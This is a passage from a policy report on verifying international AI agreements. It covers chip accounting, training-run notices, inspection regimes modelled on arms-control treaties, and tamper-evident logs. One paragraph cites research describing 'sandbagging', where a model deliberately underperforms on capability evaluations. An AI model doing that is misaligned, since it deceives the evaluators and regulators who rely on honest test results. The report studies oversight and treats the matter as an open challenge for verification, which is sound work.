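PB is the opening inventory, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing inventory. Suppose that a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 120 and ships 90. It should end the year with 530 kilograms. If the operator measures 528, then

MUF = (500 + 120 − 90) − 528 = 2 kilograms.

The missing 2 kilograms may reflect imprecise scales, uranium stuck in pipes, a clerical error or theft. Inspectors cannot identify the cause from the formula, but they can use it to calculate how much uranium the operator has to account for. A negative result also needs an explanation, since a plant with more uranium than its books show may have poor records or an undeclared source.

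The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers physical inventories the most reliable way to detect losses of nuclear material that build up over a long period. A thief who takes 50 grams a week might escape notice on any given day, but after a year an inventory would show 2.6 kilograms missing.

Under the IAEA system, plant operators do most of the accounting, but the state must set up the national accounting system and is responsible for it up to the point of verification. The state sends an initial report, then reports of changes to the inventory, and then a balance for each period with a list of the material present. AI allies would need national offices to do similar accounting because companies own most of the chips. Even an honest government cannot make an accurate declaration if it has never required its companies to report their chips.

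### The same account for chips

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they are separate items. Inspectors must allow for measurement error when they weigh powder or liquid. For countable items, DOE notes, the difference should be zero, and any other result is a sign of a problem that someone should investigate. An account for a large data centre over three months might look like this:

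| Entry | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Opening count, 1 January | 100,000 |
| Received | +12,000 |
| Shipped to other sites | −7,000 |
| Destroyed under supervision | −500 |
| Expected on 31 March | 104,500 |
| Counted on 31 March | 104,460 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 |

If the declaration lists serial numbers, the auditor can tell which 40 chips are missing and ask who last handled them. The auditor can also detect substitutions that leave the total unchanged, such as someone swapping 40 new chips for 40 obsolete ones.

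Forty missing chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would need almost 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while ten thousand would need about 289 days. An alliance should therefore add up shortages across all of a member's sites and over several periods, because a hundred sites that each lost a hundred chips would together have lost enough for a large run.

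The account also misses anything a member never declares. If a member leaves a warehouse of chips out of its declarations, those chips are missing from both the opening and the closing count, so the account still balances and auditors need other methods to find them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. The agency began strengthening its ability to check completeness in 1993, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states.

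### What each field can prove

A declaration on AI has to cover more than hardware. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, says it helps to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Physical evidence is strongest for where the chips are and weakest for what the models can do.

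**Chips and sites.** The draft treaty would require a register of chips within 120 days of taking effect, updated at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Connections matter because chips that exchange data quickly can work together on one training run. The draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to report anything.

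The type of chip matters because a simple count treats old and new models alike. The draft converts all chips into "H100-equivalents", each performing 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Members must also agree on which unit to count. Manufacturers mount chips on circuit boards and boards in servers, so one member could report three servers where another reported 24 chips.

All these entries leave physical traces. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset.

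**Transfers.** Under the draft treaty, members would announce chip movements at least 14 days ahead, and the sender and receiver of an international shipment would coordinate with the treaty's technical body. Broken and surplus chips would stay in the records until someone certified their destruction. By comparing the sender's and receiver's records, auditors can catch the double counting and omissions that troubled the WEU.

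Rented computing is harder to track. A company in one member state can train a model in a data centre in another without any chip crossing a border, so the rental leaves a record of contracts and payments but not of shipments. Each government might also assume that the other will declare the training run. An alliance could avoid this gap by requiring both governments to declare it and then removing the duplicates itself.

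For training runs above its lower threshold, the draft treaty would require a report before training starts, including all the code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors would examine the code and data under supervision. Allies whose companies compete with one another would probably settle for less, such as a notice stating the developer, the site, the number of chips, the start date and the expected FLOP. The member could add the actual total when the run ended.

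A large training run leaves some physical trace, mainly in the electricity it uses, but a data centre that answers millions of customers' questions also uses a great deal of electricity. Outside evidence can show that the chips were working. Unless auditors have a technical way to test the developer's records, they have to rely on those records to learn what the chips were computing.

**Model evaluations.** An evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can help someone design a weapon or break into a computer network. A useful entry would give the version of the model, the test, the tester, the date and the result. An evaluation leaves no physical trace, but an auditor can repeat it if the developer has kept the model. The auditor first has to confirm that the model is the same one, so the member could declare a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model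 weights that changes if anyone alters them.

Even a test run honestly may understate a model's abilities. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the open challenges of evaluation. A developer that wants to release its product quickly also has little reason to search hard for a bad result. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have introduced self-reporting requirements for developers, but concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

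Members would declare how they protect model weights from theft, through guards, staff checks, separate networks and limits on who can copy files. An auditor can test a locked door or read an access log, but can't confirm that nobody has ever copied the weights. "Two authorised employees must approve every export of weights, and the system records each approval" is therefore a better claim than "Our weights are secure", because a single export with only one approval would disprove it. Auditors would still have to take the member's word that there is no other way to get the weights out.

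### One training run in numbers

The arithmetic of a single run shows why an alliance needs more than a list of chips. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

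If a member updates its chip register every 90 days, it could start and finish a training run between two updates. The register would be accurate on both dates but would not show the run. Members therefore have to give notice of runs as well as declare chips, and auditors need records of how the chips were used over time.

Those records could form a second account, measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The data centre can supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the run would take about 69 million. A member that wanted to hide the run would have to lie about almost a third of the site's chip-hours, perhaps by saying they went to services for customers. An auditor could check that explanation against the number of paying customers.

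The time account is harder to check afterwards than the chip account, because an inspector can recount chips the next day but cannot recount the previous month's calculations. Someone has to record the work as it happens and keep the records where the operator cannot alter them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong suggests records that reveal tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Parties other than the developer can also hold these records.

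The result also depends on the assumed speed and precision. At 30 per cent of maximum speed the run would take 39 days, and at 50 per cent it would take 23. At 8-bit precision, where an H100 is about twice as fast, 100,000 chips might finish in just over two weeks. An auditor should work out a range and ask the operator for measured speeds before calling a figure suspicious.

An alliance can use similar calculations to decide whom it can leave alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24 and about 200 years to reach 10^26. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends excluding equipment that cannot support a large training run, so that people with a home computer have nothing to report. The exclusion is safe only if nobody links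 many small clusters together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case the alliance would need to check small sites too.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, offers a way to sort these different kinds of evidence. It first examines how the goals of AI governance can become concrete, checkable claims, then discusses three complementary approaches to verifying those claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

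Oversight relies on people with the authority to visit sites, read records and ask questions. It suits the chip register and the security measures, which inspectors can check in person. Whistleblower protection, which the UN lists among its verification mechanisms, could extend oversight to matters that only employees know about.

Cryptographic proof would suit claims about a computation that the developer wants to keep secret. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. A member could, for instance, prove which version of a model was tested. However, a proof covers only the statement expressed mathematically, so it would not reveal a second model that the member had left out.

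Infrastructure can mean equipment that produces evidence while a data centre operates. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would combine verification hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential computations. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

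Shih and colleagues also say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. Industry has shown some interest. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

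Allies can start with oversight, accept that their evidence about training runs is incomplete, and add these technical checks as they become available. Two rivals, by contrast, may refuse to let each other's officials into a data centre and so depend on proofs and special hardware.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP will mean something different in a few years, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. According to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the amount needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After t years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 ÷ 3^t. If chips stayed the same, the cluster needed to train it in 29 days would shrink as follows:

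| Years after the rule | FLOP for the same ability | Chips needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

The shrinking cluster also makes the auditors' work harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. If these estimates are right, a project that is almost impossible to hide in its first year could be quite easy to hide by its fifth.

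The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving in computation on its own. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computation each time someone uses it, which a limit on training does not restrict.

A fixed threshold also catches more models over time, as companies spend more on training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. An alliance that set its threshold to catch a few exceptional projects could end up processing notices for ordinary products, while new models just below the threshold matched the exceptional ones of a few years earlier. Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork but increase the number of capable models that go unreported.

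Members could write a schedule for revising a threshold into the agreement, for example dividing the number by three every January unless they vote otherwise. Companies could plan for this, but the schedule would be wrong whenever progress sped up or slowed down. Members could also let technical staff change the number as evidence arrives. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto.

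Under the draft, the old number returns if members fail to agree, which favours a member that wants to keep training without notice, since it only has to say no. An alliance could instead keep the stricter number until members agreed to relax it, though its most powerful member would probably resist. The WEU's experience is a limited guide because most of its revisions relaxed limits on Germany, which was happy to ask for them.

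Whoever revises the number needs evidence about how capable models trained with a given amount of computation now are. The draft treaty's lower threshold helps provide it, because members must report medium-sized runs and the technical body can evaluate the resulting models. Its staff would notice if models from these runs were becoming more capable. An alliance could do the same by asking for brief notices of runs of at least 10^25 FLOP and fuller notices of those of at least 10^26.

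No revision procedure can lower the threshold indefinitely. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. They propose restricting research into better training methods, which would require checks on the work of thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. Allies that want to keep developing AI are unlikely to agree to that, so they would have to rely more on evaluations and security measures, where more of the declaration depends on the member's word.

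## Inspection visits: who goes and what they may see

Members that declare chips, training runs and security measures will eventually have to let outsiders in to check those declarations. Both the host and the inspecting members will care who the inspectors are, because an engineer who works for a competitor may notice a false entry that a diplomat would miss, but may also take a trade secret back to their employer.

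### Whose inspectors

Members can send their own officials to one another's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to check on missiles. They can create a joint inspectorate with its own staff, as the WEU did with the ACA. They can also give the work to an existing organisation, as governments do when they rely on the IAEA to verify a nuclear agreement. ABACC, the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, combines the first two approaches by planning the visits itself and sending inspectors from each country to the other's sites.

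*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compares how often treaties have used these inspection models, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, and institutions supplied the inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied them 47.4 per cent of the time.

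These percentages are consistent with 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. If those are the counts, a single multilateral treaty with several mechanisms could noticeably change the result. The figures also exclude agreements without any checks, which make up nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Still, a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due only to how the mechanisms were counted.

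Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to logistics. Two states can arrange mutual visits, but the number of pairs grows quickly with membership. If each of twelve allies inspected every other ally once a year, they would make 132 visits. With 24 members, the size Pax Silica had reached by June 2026, they would make 552. A secretariat can visit each member once on behalf of all the others, and governments will find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. The ACA's discretion over France's undeclared fighters suggests a limit to this advantage.

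Using an existing inspection body would save an alliance years of preparation. The IAEA already has trained staff, equipment and legal immunities, and it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But its expertise is in nuclear material, and the allies would not want two of its members, China and Russia, to learn how their AI laboratories work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also oppose giving the IAEA this extra duty. They propose a new organisation that would borrow much from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors and long experience with private industry.

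The proposed organisation would rely first on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. It would also inspect the largest sites routinely, and other sites when something looked wrong or a member asked. In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national teams did.

Inspectors could be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits service to seven years, which drives out experienced people. An alliance could afford to pay more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 3 per cent of the $3 billion that Abecassis and colleagues give as the hardware cost of one leading cluster. Governments might struggle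 to justify such salaries to voters, but many tasks, such as reading serial numbers and checking door logs, don't require a leading researcher. Members could also lend staff or hire private auditors, though the auditors may have ties to the companies they inspect.

The nationality of the staff matters too. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary from September 2026, argues that a country without leading AI developers makes a more credible inspector. A country that has them might go easy on its own companies or use visits to study their rivals. The commentary concedes that Beijing would hardly see Australia, an American ally, as neutral, but this would not matter inside an American-led alliance. A more serious drawback is that countries without leading developers have fewer engineers who have run a large AI cluster.

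### From notice to report

The most detailed instructions for a visit come from two adversaries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments set out almost every step of an inspection in a protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. For short-notice visits to declared sites, the main time limits were:

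| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notice before the team lands | At least 16 hours |
| Team names the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| Host brings the team to the site | Within 9 hours of the naming |
| Briefings on safety and procedure | Up to 1 hour |
| Inspection | Up to 24 hours, plus 8 if the escort agrees |
| Written report | Within 4 hours of the end |

The host therefore knew that inspectors were coming to Moscow or Washington before it knew which base they would visit. The WEU's rules gave the host at least five working days' notice, even though its members were allies.

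A short-notice team had at most ten members. All were citizens of the inspecting state, and at least two had to speak the host's language. The two governments had exchanged lists of up to 200 names, and a host could refuse people on them. Inspectors received diplomatic immunity, but the host examined their equipment at the airport to make sure it had no other use. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone.

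At the site, escorts from the host government and the facility decided where the inspectors went and when. They first told the team leader how many missiles and launchers were present and provided a diagram showing where each one was, for the inspectors to check. The team could post people at the exits, and no vehicle large enough to carry a missile could leave until they had looked inside.

The inspectors could enter any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment. They could only measure smaller spaces from the outside. They could also measure a missile, but not open it. These rules let them count the missiles without seeing most of the base's other work.

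Inspectors brought tape measures, scales, radiation detectors and cameras, but could not take photographs themselves. If they wanted a picture, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Someone from each side signed every measurement when the team took it, which made the figure harder to dispute later.

The inspectors put their questions to the host through the escort, who had to answer them with an explanation during the visit. If an object or building still looked suspicious, the host had to photograph it on request. Any unresolved question went into the report with the explanation and the photograph. The host could add written comments, and both sides signed the report and kept a copy.

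The report recorded facts and open questions, and the two governments decided what they meant. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes the consultative bodies where American and Soviet or Russian officials discussed such questions. An alliance that wants every audit to end in a finding will need to name someone to decide when the inspectors and the host disagree.

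INF inspectors had little need to read files, because missiles are large enough to find and measure. In a data centre, much of the evidence is in logs and contracts, so inspectors would also need a right like the ACA's to read records and copy extracts.

Both governments used their new inspection rights heavily. According to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet colonel told the news agency TASS in August 1988 that American teams had carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks, while Soviet teams had visited 26 of the 31 sites in Western Europe and the United States. After the initial count, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States set up an agency for this work in 1988. The agency's duties under the U.S. Code include both inspecting abroad and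 escorting foreign teams at home, and officials who had worked as escorts would have known how a host could delay a visit.

### Living at the factory gate

Short visits could not show what a missile factory made during the rest of the year, so the INF Treaty also allowed permanent monitoring. Starting thirty days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American inspectors monitored a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, that had assembled banned missiles, and Soviet inspectors monitored one in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for banned missiles. The monitoring lasted thirteen years.

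Votkinsk needed watching because it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans worked mainly at the gate. The factory had to declare the contents of any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it arrived there. The inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle and scan the containers that held declared missiles. Eight times a year, they could have a container opened and look inside. Sensors monitored the factory's other exits, which were limited to two.

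At the end of each month the team leader had three days to write a report giving the number of vehicles that had left with large missiles and any measurements taken. The inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant with permission, but only for leisure. Their own government paid for their stay.

A resident team could watch chips enter and leave a data centre in the same way, keeping the chip account up to date between inventories. The team would be less able to track the centre's products, because an AI model can be sent out over a fibre-optic cable.

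### Quotas, and what happened to them

New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were for bases with deployed weapons and up to eight for other sites, such as storage depots. Every six months the two sides exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and they notified each other of changes in between. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number.

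At a missile base, the host first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host showed them its warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Because the host could not predict which missile they would choose, it had reason to be truthful about every missile on the base.

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START built on, scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.82. The ranking depends partly on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, which are highest for the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. They attribute the high scores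 to symmetry between the two superpowers, which had equal ability and equal reason to demand strict checks. An American-led AI alliance would lack that symmetry.

Despite New START's high score, its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States then began to withhold its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Inspection rights therefore depend on the host continuing to grant them. Inspections between allies would also share the weakness that the pandemic exposed, because a system of visits has no fallback if nobody can travel.

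### Managed access

Chemical inspectors often have a harder job than missile inspectors, because a private plant may have valuable processes in the same building as the equipment they need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate limits that protect secrets but still let the inspectors check compliance. These rules matter most in a challenge inspection, when the team may enter a site that the host never expected to show.

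Under the Convention's Verification Annex, the host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the team to test samples only for chemicals that the Convention covers and their breakdown products. The team would then learn whether a nerve agent was present without learning the recipe for a new medicine.

One of the listed procedures is random selective access. Suppose a plant has 40 similar laboratories and the host doesn't want to open them all. The two sides agree that the team may enter eight, and the inspectors choose which. The host cannot steer them to harmless rooms, and a competitor would learn far less than from a full tour. The host must also make every reasonable effort to show that the closed rooms have nothing to do with the suspected breach, for example by letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

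The INF Treaty had a similar rule for former missile bases. If inspectors found a covered object at least as large as the smallest banned missile, the host had to show that it was something else. The host could choose how much to reveal. It could lift part of the cover, weigh or measure the object, or satisfy the team some other way.

Managed access takes time, because the Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspection team reaches the country to let it inside the site's perimeter. Chemical traces may survive four and a half days of cleaning, but an operator could delete computer logs in minutes, which is another reason to keep copies outside the operator's control. No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the full procedure was not tested in a real case during that time.

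### When proof becomes a danger

Covers and random selection are attempts to solve the problem that an inspection revealing enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles, for instance, may show the visitors how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control.

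They express the argument as a model in which one state is tempted to arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must first be good enough to make cheating unprofitable. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two sides preserve by keeping the agreement, G is what the cheat would gain from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

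With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring must expose at least 44 per cent of attempts in each period. If success were worth more, with G = 80, the minimum would rise to 67 per cent.

The inspected state's security limits how much monitoring an agreement can allow. As monitoring improves, the inspecting state learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, until it would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the agreement. Suppose this happens when monitoring can expose more than 60 per cent of attempts. The first agreement is then workable if monitoring can expose between 44 and 60 per cent of attempts, but the second is impossible because it needs at least 67 per cent.

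In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, because the host would lose nothing by giving inspectors full access.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how severe the trade-off can be. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of a security service that concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear inspectors even without weapons to hide. Senior American officials nevertheless took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons.

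The INF negotiators found a way to allow inspections while protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In the second round of talks it proposed access to a single production site and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic waste than with protecting real secrets. Political change may also have helped. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

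A neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must trust it to report breaches and keep everything else secret, and the UN inspectorate in Iraq failed to keep what it learned secret.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed visits to investigate doubtful signals. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it would risk, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides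 also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that in AI such problems make one another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Each side restricts access because it fears espionage, which makes the other side less sure of its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and so increases the fear of espionage.

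Better technology may not break this cycle. AI tools that help inspectors find a hidden training run could also help them infer a laboratory's schedule from records that seem harmless, especially if they combine those records with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. The inspected state must also consider what future tools could extract from the records it hands over today.

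Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Equipment and procedures should filter out everything except whether the state is complying, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. His feedback loop is also a prediction, since no AI agreement of this kind exists to test it. The loop is not inevitable, because the two sides in the INF talks escaped a similar deadlock by accepting less access and better instruments. But they were protecting missile designs, which change far more slowly than AI.

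### How far an alliance softens the problem

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections are dangerous because the inspecting state could use what it learns in a war or an arms race. Allies rarely expect to fight each other, so a French officer who learned the layout of a Dutch data centre would pose little threat to the Netherlands. An allied host can therefore allow more openness without feeling unsafe.

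Friendly states can still have something to hide from each other. In the early 1930s Britain resisted arms inspections partly because of France, which it had promised to help against a German attack. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that if the French saw how few supplies Britain had, they would stop believing this promise. A member of an AI alliance might similarly refuse a visit because its security was embarrassingly poor, or because it had promised the alliance computing power it did not have.

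Even when governments are allies, a company can still be harmed if an inspection exposes its methods to a competitor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI developers have similar reasons to lobby, and they would first lobby the government with the most data centres to open to inspectors.

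Secrets may also leak outside the alliance. If inspectors from twelve countries see a laboratory's defences, a hostile intelligence service needs to recruit only one of them, or break into one office where they store their notes. The INF protocol forbade inspectors to disclose what they had learned without their government's permission, even after they had left the job. Allies could adopt the same rule, keep detailed notes at the site, and send members only the finding.

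An alliance thus removes much of the military danger of inspection visits, though most of the commercial danger remains. Allies should find it easier to agree on visits than the superpowers did, provided that companies have a say in how inspectors handle their secrets. Being allies helps less with military AI, since a member would probably shield a defence ministry's cluster as France shielded its nuclear missiles.

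### What visitors could see in a data centre

Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would reach inspections in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test the leading models, then build shared systems for exchanging data and results. Governments would then use the international AI summits to turn common practice into agreed safeguards. In the fourth phase, the agency would start monitoring compliance by checking that companies had published what they promised and by trying out remote checks on chips. Trial audits and inspections of data centres would come last. He considers this a long-term goal, and notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China.

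The trial inspections would cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors would choose chips or racks at random and check whether anyone had tampered with the built-in features that support remote monitoring. Belfield's separate plan for a chip registry would add random physical audits, from chip factories to data centres, to check that chips were at their registered locations. Both tasks resemble New START's visits, in which inspectors chose one missile and compared it with what the host had declared. But both chip checks need a common system of chip numbers, and the tampering check also needs chips with suitable features.

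Inspectors could start by counting racks. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, with eight in each server and four servers in each rack. It should have 3,125 racks. If ten inspectors worked in pairs and each pair took five minutes to check a rack, they would cover 60 racks an hour and need 52 hours to finish. Under the INF limit of 32 hours, including the extension, they could check 1,920 racks. Twenty inspectors could check all the racks in 26 hours. An alliance would have to allow more time, send more people or accept checking only a sample.

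Inspectors cannot confirm what is inside a rack from a quick look. They could choose a few servers, ask the operator to switch them off and open them, and compare the numbers on the chips with the declaration. Reading the numbers through the operator's software would be faster, but the operator could falsify the display. As under the INF protocol, inspectors would have to avoid disrupting work unnecessarily, so the two sides should agree in advance how many servers the team may open.

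| Question | What the team could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are here? | Count racks and open a random few | Chips at other sites |
| Could they train one large model together? | Trace the cables and network switches | Links to other data centres |
| Are monitoring devices intact? | Check seals and examine random chips | Tampering too subtle to see |
| Who can reach the model weights? | Test doors, read access logs, question staff | Copies made earlier or elsewhere |
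| What did the chips compute? | Compare logs with electricity records | Whether the logs are genuine |

Inspectors could adapt the INF Treaty's size rule to electricity by skipping offices and storerooms without enough power and cooling for a cluster large enough to matter, although they would still need to look for unplugged chips. Elsewhere, the operator could use managed access by covering customers' names and turning off screens before the team entered.

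Visitors would learn least about the computation itself. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proving a negative among the challenges of verifying AI agreements, and this applies to data centres. One log of an undeclared training run could prove a breach, but inspectors can't rule out such a run just by looking at racks. For that, they would need trustworthy records or instruments of their own.

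## Checking AI work without exposing secrets

An auditor could find out what a data centre had computed by repeating the work with the same weights, training data and code, but no developer would hand these over. The technical problem is to let the auditor test a claim such as "these chips trained this model for 29 days and did nothing else" while learning almost nothing beyond whether it is true.

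The second half of that claim is harder to test than the first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the halves as separate tasks: confirming that declared work happened as declared, and confirming that nobody did undeclared work. Their working paper for the American research organisation RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and covers rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It sets out six layers of verification:

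| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Functions built into AI chips log or certify what they run | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, and trusted machines repeat part of it | Needs new sensors and trusted clusters |
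| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Accomplices may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals sources | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat every layer in use. The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. The researchers warn that cheaters will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Several teams have since tested parts of the technical layers.

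### Logs that nobody can rewrite

The easiest evidence to obtain is the operator's own log of which code ran on which chips, with what data and when. A cryptographic commitment fixes the log's contents without revealing them, so the operator cannot edit the log before an audit.

The developer runs the record through a hash function, which produces a short code like the digital fingerprints that members could declare for model weights. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the record from the code or to find a second file with the same code. The developer digitally signs the code and sends it to the auditor, who notes the time. If the auditor asks for the record a year later, the developer has to produce a file that gives the same code.

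Commitments can leak information if the record is easy to guess. An auditor who suspects that the record is one of ten possible entries can hash all ten and see which result matches the commitment, so developers add a long random number to the record before hashing it. The greater limitation is that a developer can commit to a false record, and the auditor can verify only that it has not changed since the commitment.

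### Re-running part of a training run

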